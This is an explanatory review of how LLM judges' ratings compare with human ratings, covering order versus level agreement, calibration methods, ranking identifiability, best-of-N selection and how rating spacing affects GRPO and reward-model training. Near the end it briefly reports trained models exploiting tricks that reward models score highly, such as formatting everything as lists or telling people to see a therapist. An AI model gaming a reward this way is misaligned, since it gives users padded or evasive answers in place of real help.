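Before relying on a language-model judge, developers usually compare its ratings with people's. Two raters have *order agreement* if they rank the same answers in the same order. They have *level agreement* if their ratings of those answers have the same average and spread.

A judge can rank items in the same order as a human rater without agreeing on their level. Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, imagine a worker with paralegal experience who rates five AI-written case summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 on a nine-point scale, where 7 or more means usable without edits. A judge rates the same summaries 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The two rankings are identical, but the worker passes 60% of the summaries and the judge passes none. The judge's ratings could still be used to pick out the best summary, but not to estimate how many are good enough.

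### What the common measures detect

*Pair accuracy* is the share of pairs of answers that the judge puts in the same order as a person, with half credit for a tie. *Rank correlation* compares the judge's ranking of all the answers with the person's. *Linear correlation*, also called Pearson correlation, reaches 1 when the judge's ratings are a rising straight-line function of the person's. *Mean absolute error* is the average gap between the two ratings of the same answer.

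The *intraclass correlation* is the coefficient that Li and colleagues used to compare students with models, and only identical ratings bring it to 1. For two raters who both score $n$ answers, it is

$$\frac{V_a-V_e}{V_a+V_e+2(V_r-V_e)/n}$$

$V_a$ measures how much the answers' average ratings differ, $V_r$ how much the raters' averages differ, and $V_e$ the variation left over. For the worker and the judge above, these are 5, 40 and 0, so the coefficient is $5/(5+16)$, or 0.24. The judge's average is four points below the worker's, which makes $V_r$ large and lowers the coefficient.

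The table compares four possible judges with the same worker, who gave 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9.

| Judge's ratings | Pair accuracy | Rank correlation | Linear correlation | Mean absolute error | Intraclass correlation | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 100% | 1 | 1 | 4.0 | 0.24 | 0% |
| 1, 5, 7, 8, 9 | 100% | 1 | 0.95 | 1.0 | 0.74 | 60% |
| 9, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 60% | 0 | 0 | 1.6 | 0 | 60% |
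| 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 50% | Undefined | Undefined | 1.2 | 0 | 100% |

Pair accuracy and rank correlation do not detect any of the first two judges' errors. Linear correlation does not detect the first judge's harshness, and it falls only slightly in response to the second judge's uneven steps, although that judge's first step is four times as large as its last. A linear correlation of 0.95 is therefore weak evidence that a judge spaces its ratings as people do.

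The third judge matches the worker's mean, spread and pass rate exactly, but gives the worst summary the top rating. Anyone who checked only those three figures would think the judge was perfect. The mistake does increase its mean absolute error, but the fourth judge has a lower error even though it doesn't distinguish between the summaries at all.

The intraclass correlation penalises all four judges, but a developer can't tell from a low value what went wrong. It also tends to rise when the answers differ more in quality, because $V_a$ grows. This may partly explain why the students and models in Li and colleagues' study agreed much better across six benchmarks combined than on MT-Bench alone.

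Reporting a coefficient for absolute scores alongside a rank correlation helps show whether judges disagree about order or only about level. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, reports both for its three judges. The two measures were nearly identical, even for criteria on which the judges agreed poorly, so the judges didn't merely differ in severity. If the rank correlation had been much higher, the disagreement would more likely have come from differences in how they used the scale.

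### Thirty-three judges and a survey of workers

Lyu and Thompson tested how often real judges get the order right and the level wrong. They used 45,796 ratings from a survey of American workers, who rated AI responses to tasks from occupations in which they reported experience. A rating of 1 meant the response needed complete rework, 7 meant it was just sufficient without edits, and 9 meant it was of superior quality. Lyu and Thompson compared 4,501 of these ratings with those of 33 judges, each a different combination of model, prompt and training.

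All 33 judges ordered pairs of responses better than chance, and 25 had a pair accuracy of at least 0.60. But 29 of the 33 gave lower ratings than the workers on average, and the median difference was −1.18 points. The workers rated 61.1% of the responses 7 or higher, while the share for individual judges ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%.

| Rater | Pair accuracy | Average compared with workers | Rated 7 or higher |
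|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | | | 61.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.595 | −3.23 | 3.0% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen, one response at a time | 0.596 | +1.21 | 89.8% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen, several responses together | 0.658 | −0.65 | 51.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.545 | +0.12 | 78.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.507 | +0.91 | 97.9% |
| Word-frequency baseline | 0.643 | −0.05 | 43.5% |

Claude and the first version of Qwen ordered responses equally well, but the average ratings they gave were 4.4 points apart. A company that used pair accuracy to pick one would be choosing at random, and its choice would determine whether it reported that AI does almost none of this work acceptably or nearly all of it.

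Checking the average isn't enough either. GPT-OSS had the smallest bias of the judges, but it accepted 17.3 percentage points more responses than the workers did. Its ratings were less spread out than theirs, and many were at or just above the pass mark. Lyu and Thompson chose a judge using half of the tasks and tested it on the other half. The average error in the acceptance rate was 17.3 percentage points when they chose by smallest bias, 10.5 when they chose by pair accuracy, and 5.8 when they chose by the acceptance rate itself. The last method lowered pair accuracy by only 0.018.

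The word-frequency baseline is a simple formula that predicts a rating from how often each word appears in the response. It came within 0.015 of the best judge's pair accuracy and beat the median judge, which scored 0.631. The comparison somewhat favours the baseline, because Lyu and Thompson fitted it to 36,649 worker ratings that most of the judges had never seen. The same AI models also wrote the responses in both sets, so its predictions may partly reflect a model's style. Still, reaching a pair accuracy of 0.64 evidently doesn't require understanding the work.

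One change of prompt improved agreement on order but reduced agreement on level. When the fine-tuned Qwen judge saw a rated example and then all the responses to a task together, its pair accuracy rose from 0.596 to 0.658, but the correlation between its average rating for each task and the workers' average fell from 0.215 to 0.096. Its ratings had become more like a ranking within each set, and a ranking gives little information about whether the whole set is good. Lyu and Thompson found the same pattern in a second set of ratings, using criteria they had fixed in advance. But it was clear only for the fine-tuned model, and they changed the examples and the presentation at the same time, so the effect can't be attributed to either one alone.

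Only one worker rated each response, so when a judge disagrees with that worker, nobody can tell which of them is wrong. Random mistakes by workers lower every judge's pair accuracy, so the judges may order responses better than they appear to. Such mistakes can't easily explain Claude's 3.23-point gap, because they would largely cancel out over thousands of ratings. They do make the 61.1% a less certain measure of how much work was truly acceptable, since a one-point error can move a response across the pass mark.

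The averages for single occupations are much weaker evidence. Lyu and Thompson split the workers within each occupation into two halves and checked whether the halves agreed about which occupations had better responses. They estimate the reliability of the occupation averages at 0.093, where 1 would be perfect. On the usual assumptions about measurement error, even scores that matched the true quality of AI work in every occupation would correlate with these averages at only about 0.30. In 68.4% of occupations, Claude disagreed with the workers about whether most responses were acceptable, but a rule that always said most responses were acceptable would also have disagreed with them in 31.3%.

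### Calibrating a judge to people

Developers can try to correct a judge's levels by *calibrating* it. They collect human ratings for some of the answers, fit a rule that predicts those ratings from the judge's, and apply the rule to the rest. The simplest rule is a straight line, $a+bj$, where $j$ is the judge's rating. For the judge that gave 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, adding 4 to each rating corrects them all.

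A line can't repair the judge that gave 1, 5, 7, 8 and 9. The best-fitting one is $4.15+0.475j$.

| Worker's rating | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's rating | 1 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Judge's rating after correction | 4.6 | 6.5 | 7.5 | 8.0 | 8.4 |

The corrected ratings have the right average, but the second and third are half a point too high and the last is more than half a point too low. This judge's bottom step has to shrink from 4 to 1 while its top step stays the same, but a straight-line correction multiplies every step by the same number.

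Collecting more human ratings can't remove the error that comes from fitting a straight line to a curved relationship. If the average human rating for answers that the judge rates $j$ is $a+bj+g(j)$, where $g$ is curved, more data bring the fitted line closer to the best possible line, but the gap between that line and the curve remains. Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, demonstrates this with a simulated judge whose ratings have a curved relationship to GPT-4's on a scale from 1 to 5. With 100 pairs of ratings to learn from, a straight line and a flexible neural network had about the same typical error. With 1,500 pairs, the network's error was 0.320 and the line's was 0.359. Both removed nearly all of the judge's 0.71-point average bias, so a developer who looked only at averages would have missed the network's advantage. Morandi used GPT-4's scores in place of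 human ones and built the curve into the simulated judge, so the experiment doesn't show how curved the relationship is for real judges.

*Isotonic regression*, a common compromise, finds the best-fitting rule that never gives a lower calibrated rating to an answer the judge rated higher. In effect, it fits an order-preserving recoding to human data, except that it may merge neighbouring ratings. It would turn 1, 5, 7, 8 and 9 into 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9.

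Calibration can also narrow the range of scores. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), three judge models gave diagnoses lower scores than panels of doctors did. Isotonic regression raised the models' average score to match the panels', but the maximum was still 5, so the calibrated scores covered a narrower range.

When Lyu and Thompson applied isotonic regression to their judges, the average biases fell to 0.003 of a point or less. But the calibrated ratings explained at most 8.5% of the variation in individual workers' ratings. When a rule can't predict individual ratings well, it minimizes its error by staying close to the average, so the calibrated ratings bunched together. Counting those at 7 or above gave an acceptance rate that was typically still off by 10.7 percentage points. Calibrating the probability of a 7 or higher, instead of the rating, reduced that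 error to at most 0.1 percentage points.

Ignoring the judge and reusing the acceptance rate from the workers' ratings in the calibration set did just as well. Lyu and Thompson also tried using the judges to get a more precise estimate from a small sample of worker ratings, but gained very little. With 8.5% of the variation explained, a straight-line correction could shrink the typical error of the estimate by only about 4%.

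Even perfect calibration only matches the judge's scores to the human scale, including any uneven steps in it. If the workers' step from 8 to 9 covers twice as much quality as their step from 6 to 7, the calibrated judge's steps will differ in the same way. Lyu and Thompson say they don't claim their nine-point scale has interval properties.

### The Bridge model

A rule that uses only the judge's rating must treat two answers with the same rating alike, even if one got that rating because it was long. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) therefore uses an answer's length as well as its rating before applying isotonic regression, and finds that this improves the ranking of systems.

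Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, go further with a statistical model called Bridge. It assumes that each answer has a latent score $Z$, which represents how good people find it, and that people give a rating of $k$ or higher with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(Z-\alpha_k)}}$$

where $\alpha_k$ is people's threshold for that rating. The judge follows the same formula with its own thresholds $\eta_k$ and its own latent score, $\beta Z+\gamma X$. $X$ stands for features such as length, and $\gamma$ for how much more or less the judge values them than people do.

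Suppose an answer has the same latent score, 1, for people and the judge, but the threshold for a 7 is 0 for people and 2 for the judge. People then have a 73% chance of giving it at least a 7, and the judge has a 27% chance. The thresholds don't have to be evenly spaced, so Bridge can also describe a judge that gives most answers one of two or three ratings.

Nobody can observe $Z$, so Maia Polo and colleagues start with the probability the judge gives each rating, or estimate it by running the judge 50 times. They then find the thresholds and latent judge scores that best reproduce those probabilities. Fitting the human ratings to the latent judge scores and the features gives people's thresholds, $\beta$ and $\gamma$.

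The experiments with Bridge used six language-model judges and two collections of human judgments, one of ratings and one of choices between two chatbots. With 20 to 320 human labels and no features, Bridge predicted people's judgments better on average than the judges' raw probabilities did.

In the model with the features added, all six judges gave longer answers lower scores than people did. This seems to contradict the usual complaint that judges reward length. Maia Polo and colleagues attribute the conflict with one earlier study to that study's comparison of whole systems instead of single answers. Both claims could be true if judges favor long answers and people favor them even more. In that case, removing a judge's preference for long answers would make it agree with people less.

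Bridge itself assumes that the judge's latent score is a linear function of people's. If the judge is good at telling bad answers from mediocre ones but barely distinguishes good from excellent, a single $\beta$ can't describe both. Maia Polo and colleagues warn that the estimates can mislead when the model's form is wrong or an important feature is missing. The spacing of $Z$ also comes from the assumed shape of the probability formula, so Bond and Lang's objection to bell curves applies here too.

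### When a judge's ratings can't settle the ranking

Human ratings are expensive, and many leaderboards use none. In *LLMs Judging LLMs*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) ask whether a judge's ratings alone could reveal the true ranking of models, given unlimited data. They assume that every answer has a true score and that the judge sometimes gets it wrong.

When the only possible scores are pass and fail, a judge's pass rates rank models correctly if the judge treats every model alike and is more likely to pass a good answer than a bad one. Suppose it passes 80% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. A model with 60% good answers then passes 60% of the time, and a model with 50% good answers passes 55% of the time, so the better model still ranks first. But if the second model writes so confidently that the judge passes half of its bad answers, its pass rate rises to 65% and it ranks above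 the better model.

With three or more scores, those conditions are not enough. Suppose true scores are 1 for a poor answer, 2 for a middling one and 3 for a good one. The judge always scores poor and good answers correctly, but gives only half of the middling ones a 2. It is either strict or lenient, and nobody knows which. If it is strict, it gives 40% of the middling answers a 1 and 10% a 3. If it is lenient, it gives 10% a 1 and 40% a 3.

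| Model | Rated 1 | Rated 2 | Rated 3 | Average rating | True average if the judge is strict | True average if it is lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 40% | 20% | 40% | 2.00 | 2.12 | 1.88 |
| Q | 48% | 0% | 52% | 2.04 | 2.04 | 2.04 |

Only middling answers get a 2, and only half of them do. Since 20% of model P's answers got a 2, 40% must be middling. A strict judge would have given most of the other middling answers a 1, so P would be better than its ratings suggest. A lenient judge would have given most of them a 3. P is the better model if the judge is strict and Q is better if the judge is lenient, but the ratings are identical in both cases.

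Vossler and colleagues explain this with a triangle whose corners stand for all 1s, all 2s and all 3s. Each model is a point in the triangle, placed by the share of each rating it receives. Three more points show how the judge typically rates poor, middling and good answers, and they form a smaller triangle around all the models. If the corners of this smaller triangle are raised to heights of 1, 2 and 3 and a flat sheet is stretched between them, each model's true average is the height of the sheet above its point. A change in how the judge rates middling answers moves one corner, which tilts the sheet and can change which of two models is higher. With only two scores, the triangle becomes a line that slopes one way, so the order of the models can't change.

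The judge's mistakes therefore act like an unknown recoding of its scale. In the example, a rating of 2 is worth 2.6 if the judge is strict and 1.4 if it is lenient, even though the true scores are evenly spaced. Adding judges doesn't help if all that's known is each judge's share of 1s, 2s and 3s. Converting a longer scale to pass or fail may not help either, because some bad answers are near misses, and a judge will probably pass more of those than of the clearly bad ones. A model with many near misses would then get more undeserved passes than a model with few, which breaks the condition that the judge treats models alike.

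Knowing something about the judge's mistakes can be enough to recover the ranking. In the example, thirty middling answers with known scores would usually be enough to determine it, since a strict judge would give about 12 of them a 1 and a lenient judge about 3. The ranking in the example also holds for both kinds of judge if one model's ratings stochastically dominate the other's, because a 2 from either judge is worth something between a 1 and a 3. For pass-or-fail scores, Vossler and colleagues prove that the ranking can be recovered even if a judge favours its own answers, provided that it treats all other models alike and there are at least two judges and four models.

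They also checked how much this matters on five real benchmarks by allowing their judges to treat different models more and more differently. On three benchmarks, the estimated ranking hardly changed, and the old and new rankings had a correlation above 0.95. The correlation fell to 0.86 on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems on which the 19 models were hard to separate, and to 0.77 on MMLU Pro, a multiple-choice test.

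The usual margins of error don't account for this problem, because they cover only the chance involved in which questions were in the test. On Omni-MATH, standard 95% intervals contained a model's correct rank only 37% of the time. Intervals that also allowed for uncertainty about the judges contained it 74% of the time. On MT-Bench, where the models fell into clear tiers, the standard intervals contained every correct rank.

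## What selecting and training models require of ratings

A judge that ranks answers correctly but rates them all too low is good enough for some uses of ratings but not for others. The table lists five common uses, from the least demanding to the most.

| Use | What has to be right | What can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the best of several answers to one prompt | Which answer comes first | The level and spacing of the ratings |
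| Counting how many answers pass | Which side of one cut-off each answer is on | The spacing everywhere else |
| Ranking models by mean rating | The size of the steps, all along the scale and on every prompt | The zero point for each prompt, if every model answers the same prompts |
| Adding up several criteria | Also the size of a step on one criterion compared with another | The zero point for each criterion |
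| Rewarding a model during training | The same as for averages, but for answers that the model has yet to write | The zero point for each prompt |

### Picking the best of several answers

Developers often have a model write several answers to a prompt and keep the one that a judge rates highest, a method called *best-of-N*. If the ratings are 6, 7 and 9, the developer keeps the third answer, and would keep it after any recoding that preserved the ratings' order. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) makes the same point about *reward models*, which are trained to score answers.

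The correlation that developers usually report is a poor check on this ability. Suppose two answers to an easy prompt deserve 9 and 8, but the judge gives them 8 and 9. Two answers to a hard prompt deserve 3 and 2, but the judge gives them 2 and 3. The correlation over the four answers is 0.95, yet the judge picks the worse answer both times. The correlation is high because the judge scores the answers to the easy prompt above those to the hard one, which doesn't help in choosing between answers to the same prompt.

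In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg measured this problem on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. GPT-5 rated four answers to each prompt from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared these ratings with reference scores supplied with the data. The correlation was 0.47 across all the answers but fell to 0.27 after each prompt's average was subtracted. Picking the top-rated answer achieved only 21% of the improvement that perfect choices would have made over random ones. It found the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

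Ties caused much of this loss. GPT-5 used only about 20 different numbers, and gave both answers the same number in 67% of pairs. In a separate test with two answers per prompt, Landesberg also asked GPT-5 which answer was better. Ties fell from 60% to 4%, and the share of the possible improvement achieved rose from 21% to 61%. So GPT-5 could often tell apart answers that it had rated equally. But comparing every pair among four answers takes six judgements, and when Landesberg held the judging budget fixed, pairwise judging did worse than rating.

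Recalibrating the ratings doesn't solve this. When Landesberg applied isotonic regression to five judges' ratings, the correlations with the reference scores rose by about 23% on average, but the judges' choices hardly changed. A recoding that never reverses the order of two ratings can't correct a wrong choice.

The five judges differed greatly on a shared sample of 500 prompts:

| Judge | Correlation over all answers | Correlation within a prompt | Share of possible improvement |
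|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

The overall correlation ranks these judges correctly, so it is of some use in choosing a judge. But it is a misleading guide to how well a judge will choose among answers, especially if the test includes some obviously bad ones. Adding a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt raised GPT-5's correlation from 0.47 to 0.82, although GPT-5 was no better at separating close answers.

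### Counting passes

If a company sends customers only answers rated 7 or higher, it doesn't matter whether the step from 8 to 9 is larger than the step from 3 to 4. A rating error matters only if it moves an answer across the cut-off, so the judge's accuracy depends on how many answers are near the cut-off.

Zhu demonstrates this with the judge that checked science answers against lists of ten claims. With a pass mark of four claims, 96.1% of its decisions were correct, compared with 90.0% at a pass mark of six. The judge tended to credit too many claims, which changed more decisions at six because the average answer contained 5.45. Zhu also warns against replacing this check with a reliability statistic. One that takes the pass mark into account gave only 0.54 to 0.68 for scores that contained no errors. A developer therefore needs some answers whose correct scores are known, preferably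 near the pass mark. As Lyu and Thompson found, good agreement on order doesn't guarantee a good estimate of the acceptance rate.

Developers can filter training data by keeping every example rated 8 or higher, which requires only that 8 be a well-placed cut-off. They can also keep the best-rated tenth, which requires the judge to order answers to different prompts correctly. Best-of-N doesn't require this, because it compares answers to the same prompt. If the judge rates mathematics more harshly than poetry, the filter will discard good mathematics and keep mediocre poems.

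### Ranking models over many prompts

MT-Bench, released in 2023, helped make average ratings a standard way to compare chatbots. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 10, and a chatbot's score was its average rating over all the questions.

As with differences between raters, extra harshness on one type of question cancels out, but a difference in how widely the judge spreads its ratings doesn't. If a judge's ratings range from 1 to 10 on mathematics but only from 6 to 8 on poetry, the mathematics questions largely determine the ranking. The developer may want mathematics to count for more, but the extra weight comes from how the judge uses the scale, not from anyone's decision about how much mathematics matters.

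Collecting comparisons instead of ratings doesn't avoid the problem. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no training method that uses only comparisons between answers to the same prompt can always find the model a developer would most prefer. The proof needs only two models and two prompts.

1. Model H gives the better answer to a medical question, and model J writes the better poem.
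2. Two developers agree about both comparisons. One cares more about the medical question and prefers H overall, while the other cares more about the poem and prefers J.
3. The two developers would supply identical comparisons.
4. A method that uses only those comparisons must choose the same model for both developers, so it is wrong for one of them.

This argument also applies to ratings unless a one-point step means the same thing on both prompts. If nobody knows how a two-point gain on the medical question compares with a two-point gain on the poem, the two developers could give identical ratings too.

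Real training involves such trade-offs. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 test examples while training a model by *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to make the preferred answer in each pair more likely. The model improved overall but got worse on 27% of the examples.

The Bradley–Terry model, which is behind most reward models, relies on the idea that comparisons reveal strength of preference if enough people make them, since a large improvement should win more often than a small one. Whitfill and Slocum object that two improvements can win about equally often even when one matters far more. For example, nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and nearly everyone prefers safe medical advice to dangerous advice.

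### Asking people what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum also reject ordinary rating scales, because an answer rated 1 out of 5 isn't meaningfully five times worse than one rated 5 out of 5. This is true, but it only rules out treating ratings as a ratio scale, which their method doesn't require. They prove in their appendix that multiplying all the values a developer needs by the same positive number, or adding a different constant for each prompt, doesn't change which model is best. A rating scale would therefore be good enough if its steps were equal and meant the same thing on every prompt. The stronger objection is that nobody has established that rating scales meet these conditions.

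Whitfill and Slocum asked people how much they would pay to replace the worse of two answers with the better one. Five people gave more than 25,000 such figures for answers taken from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset. Naming a price reportedly took 6% to 10% longer than just choosing the better answer. They divided each person's figures by that person's standard deviation, then changed DPO so that the trained model's preference for an answer would match the scaled figures in size as well as direction.

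In the first experiment, the two candidate models differed on only three prompts, so people could say directly which model they preferred. Training with payments favoured the right model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for comparisons alone, so knowing only the order was usually enough. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, payments led to the right model 92% of the time and comparisons 33% of the time.

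The second experiment replaced people with a reward model, whose scores provided both the training data and the final test. Training on the size of each gap in score produced about 50% more reward than training only on which response scored higher. This is good evidence that the size of the gaps is useful when it is correct, but it can't show whether the gaps between people's payments are the correct size.

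The third experiment used the real payments to train a chatbot.

| Measure | Comparisons only | Payments |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred answer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, giving more weight to pairs with larger payments | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Favours the preferred answer when the difference is one of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Favours the preferred answer when the difference is one of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
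| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The method trained on payments did somewhat worse on style but made other gains that people said were worth more. Those gains are modest, and the chatbot is still weak, beating GPT-4 in 6% of comparisons.

Five dollars means less to a rich person than to a poor one, so averaging dollar amounts would give rich raters more influence. Dividing each person's amounts by their standard deviation removes that difference but, as with ratings, also removes any real difference in how much people care.

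The payments were also hypothetical, and people often name higher prices when they don't have to pay. Because only relative sizes matter, this would do harm only if people exaggerated by different proportions, such as more for improvements that sound important. A healthy rater might also truthfully say they would pay very little for a correct answer about insulin. Whitfill and Slocum want to find the model that the developer prefers, and what a rater would pay for personal use may be a poor guide to that.

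### Adding up criteria

Two datasets from 2023 made it common to train models on ratings of separate criteria. For Nvidia's HelpSteer, people rated answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rated four answers to each prompt from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness.

Many developers use UltraFeedback as a set of pairs, with the highest-scoring answer as the preferred one and another as the rejected one. If the score is an average over the criteria, an answer rated 5, 5, 5 and 1 beats an answer rated 4, 4, 4 and 3, by 4 to 3.75, even if the 1 is for truthfulness. The choice of the preferred answer then depends on the equal-steps assumption, although someone who trains on the resulting pair may think that using comparisons avoids it.

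Differences in spread between criteria cause another problem. Suppose three answers get 9, 8 and 7 for accuracy and 1, 5 and 9 for tone. The totals are 10, 13 and 16, so tone alone determines the order. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a training method, GDPO, that standardises each criterion separately before adding. Here the two criteria would then cancel, and the three answers would tie. Standardising improves the result if a standard deviation of accuracy is worth as much as a standard deviation of tone, but makes it worse if the differences in accuracy ratings are only noise.

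Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, borrow from economics a way to stop high scores from hiding a dangerously low one. An extra loaf of bread is worth more to a starving person than to a well-fed one. Each score gets a threshold for being good enough. Scores above the threshold bring smaller and smaller gains, and scores below it bring an extra penalty. With the settings they chose, a harmlessness score $r$ becomes

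$$\begin{cases}\ln(r+1) & \text{if } r>0\\ 2r & \text{if } r\le 0\end{cases}$$

An answer that scores 3 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness has the same plain total, 2, as one that scores 1 for both. After the change to the harmlessness score, the totals are 1 and 1.69, so the safer answer ranks higher.

A small model trained this way won 75% of the untied comparisons on harmlessness and was about as helpful as one trained on the plain sum. But Maura-Rivero and colleagues chose the curve by trying several settings and keeping the one with the best win rates. The spacing they found trains a better model, but it may not match people's judgements of harm.

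### What spacing does during training

*Reinforcement learning* has a model write answers, gives each one a reward, and makes highly rewarded answers more likely. Its aim is to maximise the average reward. If a model could always give its best answer, the spacing of the rewards wouldn't matter, because the best answer has the highest reward under every order-preserving recoding. But a model that improves on one prompt may get worse on another, and developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the original model. With that penalty, the ideal trained model gives an answer $y$ with a probability proportional to

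$$\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\gamma}$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ is the original model's probability, $r(y)$ is the reward, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. If $\gamma$ is 1, each extra point of reward multiplies an answer's relative probability by about 2.7, whether the point takes it from 3 to 4 or from 9 to 10. Unequal steps therefore lead directly to the wrong probabilities.

A popular method called *group relative policy optimization*, or GRPO, standardises the rewards before using them. The model writes a group of answers to one prompt, and each answer's *advantage* is the z-score of its reward within that group. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely. An uneven recoding of the ratings can change the signs of the advantages. One example is a group of three answers rated 5, 7 and 10, under the recoding that put model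 A ahead of model B.

| Answer | Original rating | Advantage | Recoded rating | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 5 | −1.14 | 5 | −1.30 |
| Middling | 7 | −0.16 | 8 | +0.16 |
| Strong | 10 | +1.30 | 10 | +1.14 |

Training discourages the middling answer on the original scale and encourages it on the recoded one. The middling answer's advantage is positive whenever its rating is above the midpoint between the weak and strong answers' ratings, the same condition that decided between models A and B. The effect is small in either direction, but training repeats it over thousands of groups. If the steps on the judge's scale are uneven in the same way each time, the errors won't cancel.

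GRPO also discards information about which prompts matter most. A group rated 7, 7 and 8 gets advantages of −0.71, −0.71 and +1.41, and so does a group rated 1, 1 and 10. A one-point improvement to a poem can therefore influence training as much as a nine-point improvement to medical advice. Whitfill and Slocum recommend collecting payments across prompts, but even if the payments were perfectly spaced, standard GRPO would remove much of what made them useful.

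An error in one rating also changes the advantages of the other answers in its group. If three answers deserve 6, 7 and 8 but the judge mistakenly gives the best one a 1, its advantage falls from +1.22 to −1.40, and the worst answer's rises from −1.22 to +0.51. In *ODRPO*, Patel, Wang and Dhillon (2026) had a Qwen3 judge rate eight answers to each of 1,000 UltraFeedback prompts, scoring each answer 16 times from 1 to 10. For some answers, the standard deviation of the ratings was about 4.5, close to the largest possible. Agreement between the 16 rankings of the same eight answers was typically 0.61, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

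### Training on ranks or thresholds

Patel and colleagues try to limit such errors by treating a rating as a series of passes and fails. An answer rated 7 passes at every point up to 7 and fails at 8, 9 and 10. Their method standardises the passes and fails at each point separately, then adds up the results. In their experiments, the best version improved the average over three benchmarks by 1.5% to 3.3% over the standard methods.

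They describe this as discarding the assumption of a linear scale, but the number of scale points between two ratings still affects the totals. In the basic version, which weights every point equally, answers rated 5, 7 and 10 get totals of −4.95, −0.71 and +5.66. After the recoding to 5, 8 and 10, they get −5.66, +0.71 and +4.95, so the middle answer again changes from discouraged to encouraged.

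A more radical approach uses only the order of the rewards. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, give the highest-rewarded answer in a group an advantage of 2 and the lowest −2, and space the others evenly between them. With three answers, the middle one gets 0 under any recoding that preserves the order.

Choi and colleagues reason that reward models learn from comparisons, so the order of two rewards is more trustworthy than the gap between them. They trained models of three sizes to summarise posts and to chat, and had GPT-5 compare the outputs with those of models trained with GRPO. At the last checkpoints they list, the rank-based models won between 49% and 59% of comparisons. These models also reached GRPO's best reward on new prompts in about half as many training steps. Some of this speed may come from larger updates at each step, since evenly spaced ranks between −2 and 2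 vary more than standardised rewards do. Choi and colleagues also connect the faster learning to larger updates.

Using evenly spaced ranks also assumes something about spacing. Suppose four answers get rewards of 9.0, 8.9, 8.8 and 2.0. GRPO gives the first three nearly equal positive advantages, from 0.61 down to 0.54, and the last one −1.73. Ranks give 2, 0.67, −0.67 and −2, so training discourages the third answer although it scored almost as high as the first. If the gaps of 0.1 are noise, ranking turns them into a strong preference. Because ranking treats large and small gaps alike, it keeps meaningless differences in gap size from affecting training, but it also discards any information those differences carry.

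### Choosing a spacing for a learned reward

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that if a reward model is trained on comparisons, any order-preserving recoding of its scores fits the same preferences between answers. A developer therefore has to choose which version to use. The raw scores are one option, although their many decimal places make them look like measurements.

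They chose a recoding by first deciding what training should achieve. An answer counts as "good" if people would prefer it to a reference answer, such as one better than 85% of what the original model writes. The trained model should write answers the way the original would if someone kept only the good ones. Comparing this aim with the formula for the ideal trained model shows that the reward has to be the logarithm of the probability that the answer is good:

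$$u=\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r-r_{\text{ref}})}}$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score for the answer and $r_{\text{ref}}$ is its score for the reference. The new reward rises almost linearly for poor answers and flattens for answers better than the reference.

The effect can be large. Suppose one answer would beat the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%. With $\gamma$ at 1, training on the raw scores multiplies the second answer's probability relative to the first by about ten, while training on the new reward multiplies it by only 1.01. A reward model probably can't distinguish two such answers reliably, so training on the raw scores would make the trained model depend heavily on small errors.

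The recoding also changes what it means to add two rewards. In this example, each raw reward is the score above the reference answer.

| Answer | Chance of being good on helpfulness | Chance of being good on harmlessness | Sum of raw rewards | Chance of being good on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 90% | 90% | 4.39 | 81% |
| Lopsided | 45% | 99% | 4.39 | 45% |

The raw sums are equal, but adding the recoded rewards amounts to multiplying the probabilities, so the balanced answer gets the higher total. This assumes that, for a given answer, people's judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness are independent. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues found that models trained on recoded rewards beat those trained on raw ones when both had moved equally far from the original model. The models trained on recoded rewards also relied less on tricks that reward models score highly, such as formatting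 everything as a list or telling people to see a therapist.

The curve still depends on the choice of reference. A more demanding reference keeps the steps large further up the scale. The method therefore gives the developer a reasoned way to choose a spacing, but it doesn't measure how much better one answer is than another.

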